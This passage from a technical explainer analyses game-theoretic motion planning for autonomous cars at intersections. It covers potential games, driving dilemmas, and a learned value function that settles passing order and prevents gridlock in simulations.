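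This looks much worse than what Le Cleac'h and colleagues found, where cars settled nearly all their disagreements by replanning. The likely reason is that those disagreements came only from different starting guesses, whereas in the test by Engle and colleagues each vehicle favoured its own best equilibrium every time, so replanning tended to reproduce the conflict.

### One cost function for both cars

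Finding a GNE is much easier if the game is a potential game, in which a single function $P$, common to all the players, registers every player's gains and losses. Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, use the following condition, where $u^i$ and $v^i$ are any two plans open to car $i$:

$$J^i(u^i, u^{-i}) - J^i(v^i, u^{-i}) = P(u^i, u^{-i}) - P(v^i, u^{-i}).$$

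Whenever one car changes its plan and the other does not, $P$ changes by exactly as much as that car's own cost.

The Go/Yield game is a potential game. With losses counted as positive costs, its potential $P$ is 0 when exactly one car goes, 5 when both yield and 17 when both go. If both are yielding and one switches to Go, its cost falls from 5 to 0, and so does $P$. If both are going and one switches to Yield, its cost falls from 20 to 3, and $P$ falls by the same 17. The two pure equilibria are the two lowest points of $P$. Cars that revise their choices one at a time lower $P$ with each switch and must stop at one of these equilibria, whereas cars that revise simultaneously can alternate between both yielding and both going.

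For trajectories, Evens and colleagues describe a simple way to obtain a potential. Give each car a cost of the form

$$J^i(u) = c(u) + d^i(u^i),$$

where $c$ is a term that all the cars share, such as a penalty for being close together, and $d^i$ depends only on car $i$'s own plan, such as its control effort or deviation from the route. Then

$$P(u) = c(u) + \sum_i d^i(u^i).$$

Minimising $P$ over all the cars' plans at once, subject to all their constraints, gives a GNE, so one optimisation replaces a set of interdependent ones. The solution also treats the cars evenly in one respect, because the Lagrange multiplier on the shared collision constraint is the same for each of them. Kim and colleagues use a potential of this kind to generate the training data for their learned value function, and *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* applies a looser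 version of the idea to many cars.

Minimising $P$ can also avoid some poor equilibria. In the standstill at 3 and 4 metres, neither car gains by reversing alone. But if the cars can reverse and the plan is long enough, minimising $P$ can produce a plan in which the westbound car backs up by a metre, lets the northbound car through and then follows, because this lowers the total cost. This works only if the solver searches widely enough. Solvers usually improve a starting guess by small steps and stop at the nearest low point. Imran and colleagues note that this solution may be congested or overly cautious. Their planner first generates different ways for the robots to pass around one another, scores the combinations and starts the potential game from the most promising ones. In simulations, three robots finished faster and kept more clearance than with a potential game that lacked this first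 step. For cars on fixed paths, the corresponding starting points would be the possible passing orders.

The price of this convenience is a restriction on the costs. Kim and colleagues write that potential games suit cooperative encounters and cannot describe objectives with zero-sum parts, where one player's gain is another's loss. For smooth costs, a potential requires the two cars' plans to interact in the same way in both cost functions:

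$$\frac{\partial^2 J^1}{\partial u^1 \partial u^2} = \frac{\partial^2 J^2}{\partial u^1 \partial u^2}.$$

If one car's planner is designed to close a gap that the other's is designed to widen, then $J^2 = -J^1$, and the two sides have opposite signs and can be equal only if both are zero.

The exclusion is slightly narrower than Kim and colleagues suggest. In a race where each car maximises its lead, $s^1 - s^2$ or $s^2 - s^1$, a car that changes only its own plan leaves the other car's distance unchanged, so $-(s^1 + s^2)$ is a valid potential. But minimising it maximises the cars' total distance, so the solution doesn't reward blocking an opponent, which is much of what racing drivers do.

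A potential also doesn't break the tie at the crossing, because $P$ is the same for both orders. The planner in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) selects the Nash equilibrium with the lowest total cost, but in the Go/Yield game the total is 3 for either order. If the westbound car's waiting cost were 4 points instead, it would go first under this rule. However, both cars would need to know each other's costs, and close to a tie, small differences in their measurements could lead them to choose different orders.

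### A missing order or a conflict of interest

Selfish driving is not necessarily the cause of gridlock, though self-interest does harm everyone in a social dilemma, where each player has a reason to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off. *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* (2023), published in *Games*, tests whether automated vehicles face such dilemmas when they make a series of decisions instead of one.

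The study divides an intersection of two roads into cells. At each step, a vehicle either moves forward one cell or stays where it is. Every step costs time, and a collision costs both vehicles extra. Each vehicle learns two policies, a cooperative one and a defecting one, by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each possible action. The reward for a step is

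$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{action}} + w\,r_{\text{social}},$$

where $r_{\text{social}}$ stands for a shared goal such as road safety. The weight $w$ is larger for the cooperative policy. In each round of training, the program pairs vehicles at random from a pool, and each vehicle randomly picks one of its policies to use and improve. The vehicles therefore learn from many opponents, as they would on a road, and not from a single fixed partner.

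After training, pairs of vehicles play all four combinations of policies. At the intersection, each payoff is the average of 1,000 simulated runs. Let $X$ be a vehicle's payoff when both cooperate, $Z$ when both defect, $Y$ when it cooperates and the other defects, and $U$ when it defects and the other cooperates. In the study, a game counts as a dilemma if $X > Z$, $X > Y$ and $2X > Y + U$, and if there is also at least one temptation to defect, either $U > X$ or $Z > Y$. With both temptations, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other vehicle does.

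Some starting positions at the intersection met all these conditions, with both temptations present. To avoid a crash, somebody has to stop and lose time. The highway game had two lanes and rewarded vehicles for forming a platoon, a coordinated group behind a leader. In that game, cooperating earned a vehicle more reward whether the other vehicle cooperated or not, so no dilemma arose. This result depends a good deal on rewarding each vehicle directly for the cooperative outcome. A highway game about squeezing into a gap might well give a different result.

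The intersection result shows only that crossing is a dilemma from some starting positions. The study acknowledges that its actions are coarse and its pool of vehicles is small. Each vehicle also sees only its own road, which probably makes yielding less useful than it is for a car that can watch the cross traffic and time its approach.

By the same definition, the Go/Yield game is not a dilemma. If yielding counts as cooperating, then $X = -5$, $Y = -3$, $U = 0$ and $Z = -20$. The condition $X > Y$ fails because a car loses less by yielding to one that goes than it does when both yield. With different payoffs, the game could be a dilemma. Suppose two yielding cars quickly settled who would go first and lost only 1 point each, while two that both went only scraped past each other and lost 2.5 each. Going would then be better whatever the other car did, but both cars would end up with −2.5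 instead of the −1 they would get if both yielded.

In the original Go/Yield game, a convention that sets the order is enough. In that altered game, a convention alone would fail, because a car that was supposed to yield would gain by going anyway. Some penalty or reward would have to change the payoffs, so *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* recommends regulation and incentives.

If the designers of both cars cared only about the cars' total payoff, but the cars still had to choose independently and with the same probability, the best probability of going would be $7/44$, about 16 per cent. Each car's expected payoff would rise from −4.55 in the mixed equilibrium to −4.44. By this rough comparison, removing selfishness adds about a tenth of a point, while agreeing on an order adds about 3.

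The gridlock in the simulations by Kim and colleagues looks more like a coordination problem than a dilemma. Both cars would have got across whichever went first, and neither gained anything from the other being stuck. Each would rather go first, but going second is still better than a standstill.

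## How a value function learned from game solutions makes one car yield

Gridlock could be avoided by working out a passing order before the cars reach the junction. Kim and colleagues solve many two-car games in advance, train a small neural network to predict how each game turns out, and give both cars the same network. Each car still plans only one second ahead, but the network's prediction replaces distance travelled as the terminal cost. They call the method implicit game-theoretic MPC because neither car solves a game while driving.

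Solving the game while driving would take too long. For the crossing where one car goes straight and the other turns left, Kim reports a solving time of 14.4 seconds, but the planner needs a new plan every tenth of a second. The ALGAMES solver can update more than 60 times a second, though according to Kim only with up to three vehicles and simplified dynamics. An onboard solver would also need to know the other car's dynamics and objectives. The learned method still depends on that knowledge, but during training, where the games assume that both cars have the same dynamics and limits.

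### Solving the games offline

Each training game starts from a randomly drawn joint state, which gives the position and speed of both cars. It lasts $N_G = 200$ steps of 0.1 seconds. Twenty seconds is normally enough for both cars to cross, one after the other. To solve the game, Kim and colleagues minimise the potential function

$$\Phi(\mathbf z, \mathbf u) = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{N_G-1} \ell^i_k(z^i_k, u^i_k) - s^i_{N_G}\Big).$$

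Here $\mathbf z$ and $\mathbf u$ contain the states and inputs of both cars over the whole game. The function $\ell^i_k$ is car $i$'s running cost at step $k$, which depends on its state $z^i_k$ and input $u^i_k$, and $s^i_{N_G}$ is the distance car $i$ has covered along its route when the game ends. Both cars must obey their dynamics and limits and stay at least $d_{\min}$ apart at every step. For the intersection, Kim treats the game as one central optimisation over both cars and solves it with IPOPT, a general-purpose solver.

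The expression in the large brackets is one car's cost. It includes nothing about the other car, so the cars affect each other only through the collision constraint. The two passing orders give different equilibria, and minimising the sum selects the one with the lower combined cost. A dispatcher in charge of both cars would choose the same plans, so the "game-theoretic" solution at the intersection is also the cooperative one.

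It is less certain that the solver always finds the minimum of $\Phi$. Kim and colleagues point out that $\Phi$ is convex, but this guarantees that any low point a solver reaches is the lowest only if the constraints are convex too. The collision constraint is not convex, because the safe plans for the two passing orders form separate groups.

Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026), in *Learning monotone game-theoretic linear MPC*, use a standard result on when a game has exactly one variational equilibrium, the usual kind, in which the players face the same multipliers on their shared constraints. The result requires strong monotonicity, roughly the counterpart of convexity for games, and a convex set of allowed joint plans. At the crossing, that set is not convex. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes the same difficulty in highway merging,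 where the cost is quadratic but the collision constraints create several local minima.

A solver may stop at the nearest local minimum. Solving every training game twice, starting from a different guess for each crossing order, would guard against this. Engle and colleagues suggest generating the training data with their nested search, which does compare equilibria.

### Turning each game into two examples

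Once a game is solved, Kim and colleagues record a single number, the reward:

$$R^1 = R^2 = s^1_{N_G} + s^2_{N_G}.$$

The reward is the sum of the distances the two cars have reached along their routes by the end of the game. Both cars receive the same reward, however unequally they contributed to it. It leaves out the running costs, so a solution with hard braking scores as well as a gentle one with the same total distance.

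Each game supplies two training examples, one from each car's side. For car $i$, with $j$ as the other car, the network's input is

$$\tilde x^i = \big(\tilde z^j,\ \tilde z^i - \tilde z^j\big), \qquad \tilde z^i = (s^i, v^i, sc_i).$$

The first half describes the other car by its position $s^j$ along its route, its speed $v^j$ and a role code $sc_j$. The second half gives the differences between the two cars. Steering and sideways position are missing because Kim and colleagues assume the cars stay on the centre line of their lanes.

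The role code is a signed whole number. Its size, from 1 to 8, identifies the pair of manoeuvres, and its sign shows which of the two roles the car has. On routes SN and ES, for example, the straight-going car has code +6 and the left-turning car has code −6. Suppose the straight-going car is 12 metres along its route at 2.5 metres per second, and the turning car is 18 metres along its route at 4.5 metres per second. The straight-going car's input is (18, 4.5, −6, −6, −2, 12), and the turning car's is (12, 2.5, 6, 6, 2, −12).

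The eight pairs cover straight crossings, left turns and merges. The junction looks the same from all four sides, so each pair also represents its rotated versions. The list omits pairs in which both cars turn right because those cars do not get in each other's way.

Kim and colleagues collected about 2,000 samples for each pair. At 14.4 seconds a game, 2,000 games would take eight hours, which is tolerable for work done once. They then trained a separate network for each pair, so within a network the size of the role code is fixed and only its sign varies. Besides the sign, the varying quantities are the two positions and two speeds. In these four dimensions, 2,000 samples are about as dense as a grid with six or seven values along each axis. Kim and colleagues recommend concentrating the samples where the cars can affect each other, since covering every possible state is impractical.

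The network itself is simple. Each layer computes

$$y_l = \tanh(W_l\, y_{l-1} + b_l),$$

where $y_0$ is the input $\tilde x^i$ and the weights $W_l$ and offsets $b_l$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The intersection networks have two layers and a hidden width of 128. The training program reduces the mean squared difference between the predicted and recorded rewards, after rescaling the inputs and rewards, and stops early to avoid overfitting. The result is the game-theoretic value function, $V_{GT}$. Given the state of both cars, it estimates how far they will have got, in total, 20 seconds later.

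### Starting states without a solution

The solver finds no plan for some starting states, for instance when both cars are too close to the conflict zone and moving too fast to avoid each other. Kim and colleagues keep these states in the data and assign them low rewards.

Training the network without the failed starts could lead it to predict excellent results for two cars rushing at the junction together. In the remaining games, a car that starts further along its route and at a higher speed will often end up further ahead, and the network could extend that trend to the starts that were removed. Keeping the failed starts gives it examples of what happens in those cases.

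A solver can also fail for numerical reasons. A harmless state would then get a low reward, and the cars would be needlessly cautious around it.

Research on a similar game supports the idea of training on states near a collision. In *Approximating Discontinuous Nash Equilibrial Values of Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (2022), Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues simulated two cars approaching an uncontrolled intersection at 18 to 25 metres per second. Each car's objective was to cross with little braking or acceleration, with a large penalty for a collision. They trained one network on about 1,700 solved games, deliberately starting the cars at similar distances and speeds, where collisions and near-collisions are most common. They trained another network without solved games, only to satisfy the differential equation that the value function must obey.

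Each network then controlled both cars from 600 new starting states. When both cars used the smaller of two collision zones, the network trained on solved games led to avoidable collisions in 1.67 per cent of cases, while the network trained on the equation alone led to them in 84.8 per cent. The value drops abruptly at the edge of the collision region, and that edge takes up so little of the state space that random sampling mostly misses it. A third network, trained on both 1,000 solved games and the equation, had no collisions in this test.

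### The learned cost inside the planner

On the road, each car solves the same ten-step MPC problem as before, with the same running penalties and constraints. Only the terminal cost changes, to $-V_{GT}$:

$$\min_{u^i}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\big(\text{running penalties at step } k\big) - V_{GT}(\tilde x^i_N), \qquad N = 10.$$

The minus sign is there because the solver minimises while the car should seek a high reward.

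The network's input $\tilde x^i_N$ combines the car's own state at the end of the plan with the other car's forecast state at the same moment. The car can choose only its own state, so planning within the one-second plan is still predict-then-plan. $V_{GT}$ accounts for the other car's response after the plan ends. If a car ends its plan a metre further forward, the predicted reward changes by that car's own gain and by whatever the other car gains or loses over the next 20 seconds. The maximum-progress cost $V_{MP}$ left out the effect on the other car.

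To use $V_{GT}$, the solver must compute how the prediction changes when the planned final position or speed changes a little. Kim and colleagues make this possible by writing the trained network into the optimisation problem as an ordinary formula. They keep the network small because the solver repeats the calculation many times for each plan and has to finish ten plans a second. The smooth tanh function also helps. In Zhang and colleagues' intersection experiments, tanh networks led to safer driving than networks built from ReLU, a common function with a kink.

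A network can predict the reward well and still get these slopes wrong. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) found that a small value error did not guarantee safe driving. In one set of tests, the cars used collision zones of different sizes. A network with an average value error of 79 caused avoidable collisions in 0.5 per cent of cases, and one with an error of 9.4 caused them in 3.5 per cent. The extended study concludes that fitting the slopes as well as the values is the key to safety.

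Kim and colleagues fit only the values. This is less likely to cause collisions in their planner, which has a separate collision constraint and a safety controller, than in the work of Zhang and colleagues, who used the value network to control the cars directly. But neither safeguard can correct a slope that sends both cars forward at the wrong moment so that they block each other.

### What an extra metre is worth

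A simplified calculation shows why adding up the cars' progress makes one of them hold back. Suppose both cars travel at 5 metres per second, and each must travel 8.5 metres to get its whole length across the conflict zone. Let $s^1$ and $s^2$ be their positions, measured so that equal values mean equal distances from the zone. Assume also that a car that waits loses only the distance it would have covered in that time.

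If car 1 goes first, car 2 loses $8.5 - (s^1 - s^2)$ metres. If car 2 goes first, car 1 loses $8.5 + (s^1 - s^2)$. The smaller loss comes from sending the leading car first. As long as the lead is less than 8.5 metres, the reward after 20 seconds is therefore

$$R = s^1 + s^2 + 200 - \big(8.5 - |s^1 - s^2|\big) = 2\max(s^1, s^2) + 191.5.$$

An extra metre for the leading car is worth two metres to the pair, because the other car can then follow a metre sooner. An extra metre for the following car is worth nothing, because it has to wait until the same moment anyway. The learned value function therefore has a slope of two for the leader and zero for the follower, whereas $V_{MP}$ had a slope of one for each, so both kept going. The steeper slope gives the leader more reason to keep going, while the small running penalties on acceleration are now enough to make the follower ease off. Very close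 to the zone, the low rewards for unsolvable starts should make the follower's slope negative.

Speed also matters, though the calculation leaves it out. A car that has slowed to 2 metres per second and accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared falls 3 metres behind a car still travelling at 5 metres per second before it matches that speed. A car that has stopped completely falls 8.3 metres behind. The recorded games contain this difference, which $V_{MP}$ did not account for.

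Rewarding total progress can turn a small lead into a clear order, but it cannot create a lead when the cars are exactly level. Each car then gains by pulling ahead, so both may try. A smooth network rounds off the corner in $\max(s^1, s^2)$, and if nothing else distinguishes the cars, its slope at a tie is one for each car, as with $V_{MP}$.

### The left-turning car goes first

Kim and colleagues show the method at work on routes SN and ES, from the same standing start that ended in gridlock with $V_{MP}$.

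After 4 seconds, as the cars approach the junction, $V_{GT}$ scores the straight-going car's plans highest if they end 10 to 13 metres along its route at 2 to 3 metres per second. The turning car's plans score highest if they end 17 to 20 metres along its own route at 4 to 5 metres per second. The straight-going car's planner therefore accelerates gently, while the turning car's planner accelerates hard.

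At 6 seconds, the turning car is in the middle of the junction at top speed, whereas the $V_{MP}$ cars were braking at full force at that time. The high scores for the straight-going car have moved to greater distances and higher speeds, so it starts to speed up while the other car is still clearing the conflict zone. The straight-going car accelerates to full speed once the turning car is out of its path. Both cars are through the junction by 12.5 seconds.

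The run in which the two routes merge gives a cleaner comparison of speeds. After 4 seconds with $V_{GT}$, one car was doing 2.3 metres per second and the other 4.6, whereas both were doing 3.5 under $V_{MP}$. The combined speed is almost the same, but one car is now twice as fast as the other. By the formula from *LIVEPOINT*, that difference is enough to settle which car goes first if both are 4.5 metres long and the same distance, at least 4.5 metres, from the point of conflict. The faster car probably gained its speed because $V_{GT}$ rewards ending a plan at high speed.

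Kim also compares the SN–ES run with the solution of the full 20-second game. The cars cross in the same order and their positions match closely, though their speeds differ slightly during acceleration. A ten-step plan with $V_{GT}$ thus came closer to the game solution than the 100-step plan with $V_{MP}$, which reversed the order.

In another run, Kim removed the exchange of plans and had each car extrapolate the other's current motion. The turning car still went first. Kim argues that $V_{GT}$ stores the order, so the forecast only has to be good enough to avoid a collision over the next second. That fits the result, but the forecast also supplies half of the network's input, so a forecast that puts the other car in the wrong place could still lead to the wrong order.

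### Identical software, different roles

Both cars run the same planner with the same network. Because they share the reward, the network should predict the same reward from either side for a given joint state. But each car can change only its own part of that state. The straight-going car searches for a better final position and speed for itself while treating the turning car's final state as fixed, and the turning car does the reverse. In the simplified calculation, the predicted total was the same for both cars, but an extra metre added two metres to that total for one car and nothing for the other.

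The role code matters when the manoeuvres differ. Let $c_1$ be the distance that the pair loses from level positions if car 1 goes first, and $c_2$ the distance it loses if car 2 does. If car 1 has a lead of $\lambda$ metres, the losses become $c_1 - \lambda$ and $c_2 + \lambda$, so car 1 should go first only if

$$\lambda > \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2}.$$

Suppose the cars lose 10.5 metres of progress if the straight-going car goes first and 8.5 metres if the turning car does. The turning car should then go first when the two are level, and the straight-going car should go first only when it leads by more than a metre. The network can't distinguish the two cars from positions and speeds alone, but it can from the sign of the role code. Qi and colleagues proved that identical deterministic planners make the same move in a symmetric state. Their proof does not apply here, because swapping a car marked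 +6 with one marked −6 changes the state.

For two cars going straight on crossing roads, the list of routes gives the positive sign to the car that comes from the other's right. A priority-to-the-right rule uses the same information, and in the published run the car from the right goes first. But in the merging run, the car that goes first comes from the other's left. The solver was maximising progress and had no traffic rule to follow. Three runs are too few to reveal a pattern, and the starting positions may have determined which car went first in each.

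Two cars that face each other and both turn left are a harder case. Rotating the junction by 180 degrees swaps the two cars, so their roles are identical. Kim and colleagues list each of these pairs twice, with the signs reversed the second time, so the routes alone do not determine which car is positive, and the cars have to agree on it in some other way. If both took the positive sign and were exactly level, they would have the same inputs and make the same moves. The $V_{MP}$ cars gridlocked from all 100 starting positions in this manoeuvre.

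Even an agreed sign helps with an exact tie only if the training data treat the two signs differently. If the solver always finds the better order, the rewards stay the same when the signs are swapped, and only small irregularities in the fitted network can break the tie. But suppose its starting guess leads it to send the positive car first in every close encounter. In the simplified calculation, the recorded reward is then

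$$R = 2s^{+} + 191.5,$$

where $s^+$ is the positive car's position. An extra metre for the positive car is worth two metres, and one for the other car is worth nothing, even when they are level. A habit of the solver would have become a rule of the road.

### What "learned" means here

The network is fitted to a table of starting states and rewards, and a solver had already chosen the passing order in every successful game. No car drives during training, so the cars don't discover the benefit of letting another car go first by trial and error. If the potential function counted one role's progress twice, more of the solutions would send that car first, and the network would reproduce this just as accurately.

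The same method can also teach a car to block instead of yield, depending on which games its designers choose to solve. Kim and colleagues apply it to a two-car race, with a reward of $s^i - s^j$, the car's lead over its opponent, and about 1,800 samples from games of 25 steps. In one simulated race, the leading car was 10 per cent slower than its pursuer. When both cars used the maximum-progress cost, the faster one had overtaken by the 7.9-second mark. When both used the learned value function, the slower car stayed ahead.

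Kim and colleagues start with a known game and train a network to learn its outcome. Bemporad and Tatarenko contrast this with their own method, which starts with recorded behaviour and infers the costs of a game whose equilibrium would reproduce it. Applied to recordings of considerate drivers, such a method could in principle learn how much weight they give to other people's delay. $V_{GT}$ contains no evidence of this, only the equal weights that Kim and colleagues put into the sum.

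*Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2026), from the same Berkeley group as Kim, describes a method closer to learning by practice. The agents repeat a task, store the successful runs and use the remaining costs from those runs to judge new plans. Because such a game can have many equilibria, the agents agree beforehand on which plans are acceptable and how to choose among them. They must also apply these rules to the same candidates, with the same tie-break. Pustilnik and Borrelli warn that when the problem is not convex, the solver's results may not be equilibria.

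With implicit game-theoretic MPC, the rule for which car goes first is set before the cars set off. The potential function ranks the possible orders, the solver settles the close cases, and both cars carry a copy of the network trained on the results. This works like a traffic convention, except that the order can depend on the cars' positions and speeds. The copies have to match, because if the cars' networks were trained on data from solvers that settle close cases in opposite ways, each network could fit its own data well, but two cars that arrived level might both go or both hold back.

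## What the tests of the learned value function show

Each example so far follows one pair of cars from one starting position. To test the planners more widely, Kim and colleagues simulated 100 starts for each of eight pairs of manoeuvres, with both cars using either the maximum-progress cost $V_{MP}$ or the learned value function $V_{GT}$. Each car started from rest at a random point between the beginning of its route and halfway to the junction, and each run lasted 15 seconds.

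A run counts as feasible only if both planners find a valid plan at every step, so the safety controller never has to take over. The last two columns give the average time needed to compute one plan.

| Pair of manoeuvres | Feasible, $V_{MP}$ (%) | Feasible, $V_{GT}$ (%) | Gridlock, $V_{MP}$ (%) | Gridlock, $V_{GT}$ (%) | Seconds per plan, $V_{MP}$ | Seconds per plan, $V_{GT}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
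| 1. Straight and left turn, merging | 25 | 99 | 6 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| 2. Two left turns from neighbouring roads | 1 | 97 | 80 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| 3. Two straight routes, crossing | 37 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.10 |
| 4. Left turn and oncoming right turn, merging | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| 5. Straight and right turn, merging | 93 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 6. Straight and left turn from the right, crossing | 0 | 99 | 43 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.10 |
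| 7. Two opposing left turns | 0 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| 8. Left turn across oncoming traffic | 1 | 98 | 57 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.084 |

The names follow the list of routes. For the sixth pair, Kim and colleagues write that both cars head for the same exit, but in the list one goes north and the other south, so their paths cross.

Over all 800 starts, $V_{MP}$ led to gridlock 309 times and stayed feasible 252 times, while $V_{GT}$ never led to gridlock and stayed feasible 791 times. This does not prove that gridlock is impossible with $V_{GT}$. At the 95 per cent confidence level, zero cases in 800 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. At that rate, a fleet whose cars met one another at junctions 10,000 times a day would end up in gridlock about 40 times a day.

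The hardest starts are probably those where the two cars are almost the same distance from the junction. If the junction lies about 20 metres along each route, as it appears to in the published run, the random starts span about 10 metres. The cars' distances to the junction would then differ by less than half a metre in roughly one run in ten, and $V_{GT}$ avoided gridlock in those runs too. But random draws almost never make the distances exactly equal, so the tests don't show what happens when two cars with identical roles, such as opposing left turns, start at exactly the same distance.

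Kim and colleagues do not report crossing times for these runs. Two cars that slowly took turns crossing but finished within 15 seconds would score as well as two that crossed quickly.

### Why some manoeuvres jam and others recover

The baseline had little trouble when one car turned right. That car reaches the shared exit after a short curve, while the other has to cross most of the junction first, so the cars usually pass one after the other without planning to.

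In the merge between a straight-going car and a left-turning one, $V_{MP}$ stayed feasible in only 25 of the 100 runs, but just six runs ended in gridlock. So in at least 69 runs, a planner ran out of valid plans at some point but the cars did not end up stuck. For the left turn from the right, no run stayed feasible, yet 57 of the 100 avoided gridlock. An emergency stop leads to gridlock only if it leaves the cars blocking each other.

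How easily that happens depends on the angle at which the routes meet. Suppose both routes are straight, the cars' directions of travel differ by an angle $\theta$, and both cars stop $a$ metres short of the point where the routes meet. The cars are then $2a\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. If one drives on while the other waits, the distance between them shrinks to $a\sin\theta$ at its smallest. They can therefore stop without breaking the collision constraint and still block each other if

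$$\frac{d_{\min}}{2\sin(\theta/2)} \le a < \frac{d_{\min}}{\sin\theta}.$$

The closer the cars come to meeting head-on, the more stopping positions leave them stuck. With a required distance of 5 metres, the blocking range is 9.7 to 10 metres for routes that meet at 30 degrees, 3.5 to 5 metres at a right angle, and 2.9 to 5.8 metres at 120 degrees.

The results roughly follow this pattern. The three merges ended in gridlock in at most 6 per cent of runs, and two straight routes crossing at a right angle did so in 22 per cent. The two pairs in which a left turn crosses a straight route, at a somewhat wider angle, reached 43 and 57 per cent. Opposing left turns, where the cars meet almost head-on, always ended in gridlock. At a wide junction, human drivers can often turn in front of each other, but the simulated cars had to stay close to fixed centre lines. The exception to the pattern is the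 pair of left turns from neighbouring roads, which ended in gridlock in 80 per cent of runs even though the paths cross at roughly a right angle. The crossing angle does not explain this result.

### Computing time and speed

$V_{GT}$ increases the computing time per plan by about a fifth on average. For two of the pairs, the average was 0.10 seconds, the whole interval between plans, so some plans probably took too long. Kim and colleagues suggest that a faster solver would help.

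One of those two pairs is the straight-going car and the left-turning car from the right, for which the full game took 14.4 seconds to solve. The saving in total computing is smaller than it appears from these figures, because each car computes 125 plans during a 12.5-second crossing, which takes 12.5 seconds at 0.10 seconds per plan. The main gain is that the car can act on its first plan after a tenth of a second and spread the rest of the computing over the drive. It can also correct its plan as the other car moves, whereas a game solved once in advance gives a fixed plan.

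Delays matter more on a real vehicle, which keeps moving while its planner works. Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Strategizing at Speed*, measured the effect in drone races. They gave two planners the same cost function. The game-theoretic planner computed an equilibrium with its opponent, and the other assumed the opponent would keep a constant velocity. When the simulation paused while the planners computed, the game-theoretic planner won every race. When the clock kept running, it still dominated when the attacking drone's top speed was 2 metres per second, but lost its advantage at 3 metres per second. It took about 60 milliseconds per plan on average, but occasional delays of more than two seconds left the drone without valid instructions.

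Papuc and colleagues then trained a neural network to produce the game-theoretic plans directly, in 3.5 milliseconds. The network beat both planners at the higher speed, even when computing time counted. This supports moving the slow computation offline, but it also shows that a planner's results can change considerably once computing time is included.

The cars in the intersection tests never exceed 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour). At 50 kilometres an hour, a car braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop, but a one-second plan covers only 14. The collision constraint would detect a stationary car 18 metres too late for braking at that rate, and only $V_{GT}$ could make the car slow down earlier. In the low-speed tests the network mainly settles the passing order, but at normal town speeds it would also be needed to avoid emergency stops.

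### Cars that do not share their plans

All 800 runs relied on shared plans. In the single run where Kim replaced them with a simple forecast, the left-turning car still went first, and the two cars had settled the encounter by the eighth second.

Kim describes the forecast as constant-acceleration in the text but as constant-velocity in a figure caption. The difference is small over a one-second plan. If a car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, a constant-velocity forecast is wrong by only 1 metre after one second. (One sentence in the dissertation also has the turning car yielding in the original run, but Kim's detailed descriptions of the runs with $V_{GT}$ consistently have it going first.)

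Kim calls the behaviour nearly identical to that with shared plans. The order was the same, but the states that $V_{GT}$ favoured after 4 seconds differed. For the turning car, it favoured plans ending about 10 metres along the route, compared with 17 to 20 metres with shared plans. For the straight-going car, the distance was about 8 metres, compared with 10 to 13 metres. The speeds also differed a little, so the cars may have been making slower progress.

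This is encouraging evidence that the method does not need perfect forecasts, but it comes from a single run. The simple forecast also replaces only part of the information the cars exchange. Each car still needs the other's route to choose which network to load and which role code to use. Without communication, it would have to infer the route from the other car's indicators, lane position or movement, and a mistake could lead the two cars to use different networks.

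### Four cars at once

Kim also tested $V_{GT}$ at an intersection with four cars, although the networks were trained only on two-car games. The cars crossed without a collision and in the same order as in the solution of the full four-car game, but slightly later. Kim attributes the delay to each car planning for itself, whereas the game solution coordinates all four. Ten-step planners without the learned value function deadlocked from the same start.

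The test consists of one run, and its description is incomplete. Kim labels the cars as one northbound, one southbound and two eastbound, which may be a mistake for one eastbound and one westbound. In describing the test, Kim does not explain how a car combines the outputs of networks that each take only two cars as input, but suggests that many junctions break down into a series of two-car encounters, in which a car yields to one neighbour, negotiates with another and ignores a third.

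Splitting the problem into two-car decisions can fail even if each decision is sensible. Suppose four cars arrive at the same time from the four roads, all going straight, and the network lets the car from the right go first whenever two cars arrive together. Each car then waits for the one on its right, and none moves. Kim acknowledges that separate two-car decisions can miss cases where three or more cars depend on one another, and considers a single value function for all the cars the better solution.

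That would require much more training data. Each existing network covers only one manoeuvre pair at one symmetrical junction, and Kim and colleagues say that the method does not yet generalise to other layouts. At the earlier estimate of eight hours of solving per pair, the eight networks for a single layout take about 64 hours of computing. The games are solved offline, but they take longer to solve with each additional car.

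### Foresight or interaction?

From the four-car run, Kim concludes that the game-theoretic terminal cost, not the planning horizon, gives the cars the foresight to resolve the conflict. Both planners used ten-step plans, but $V_{GT}$ was learned from 20-second games, while $V_{MP}$ scored only the distance covered by the end of a one-second plan. Replacing $V_{MP}$ with $V_{GT}$ therefore extends the terminal cost much further into the future and also makes it include how the other car will respond. The gridlock figures cannot separate these two effects.

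Planning further ahead may by itself account for much of the improvement. When Kim lengthened the $V_{MP}$ plans to ten seconds, the deadlock ended and the cars got through, though in a different order from the game solution. In that case, modelling the interaction may have mainly affected which car went first. This evidence is weak because it comes from only one starting state.

A fairer baseline would have the same network, inputs and 20 seconds of foresight, but would predict a car's progress assuming that the other car keeps to its forecast. If that planner also avoided gridlock, foresight would be the main explanation; otherwise, the test would suggest that a planner also needs to account for how the other car responds.

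The drone races come closer to such a controlled comparison, because both planners used the same cost function and differed mainly in how they modelled the opponent. When computing time was ignored, the planner that modelled the interaction won every race. However, modelling an opponent's reactions is especially useful in a race, where the opponent is trying to stay in front, whereas at a crossing both cars benefit when one gives way.

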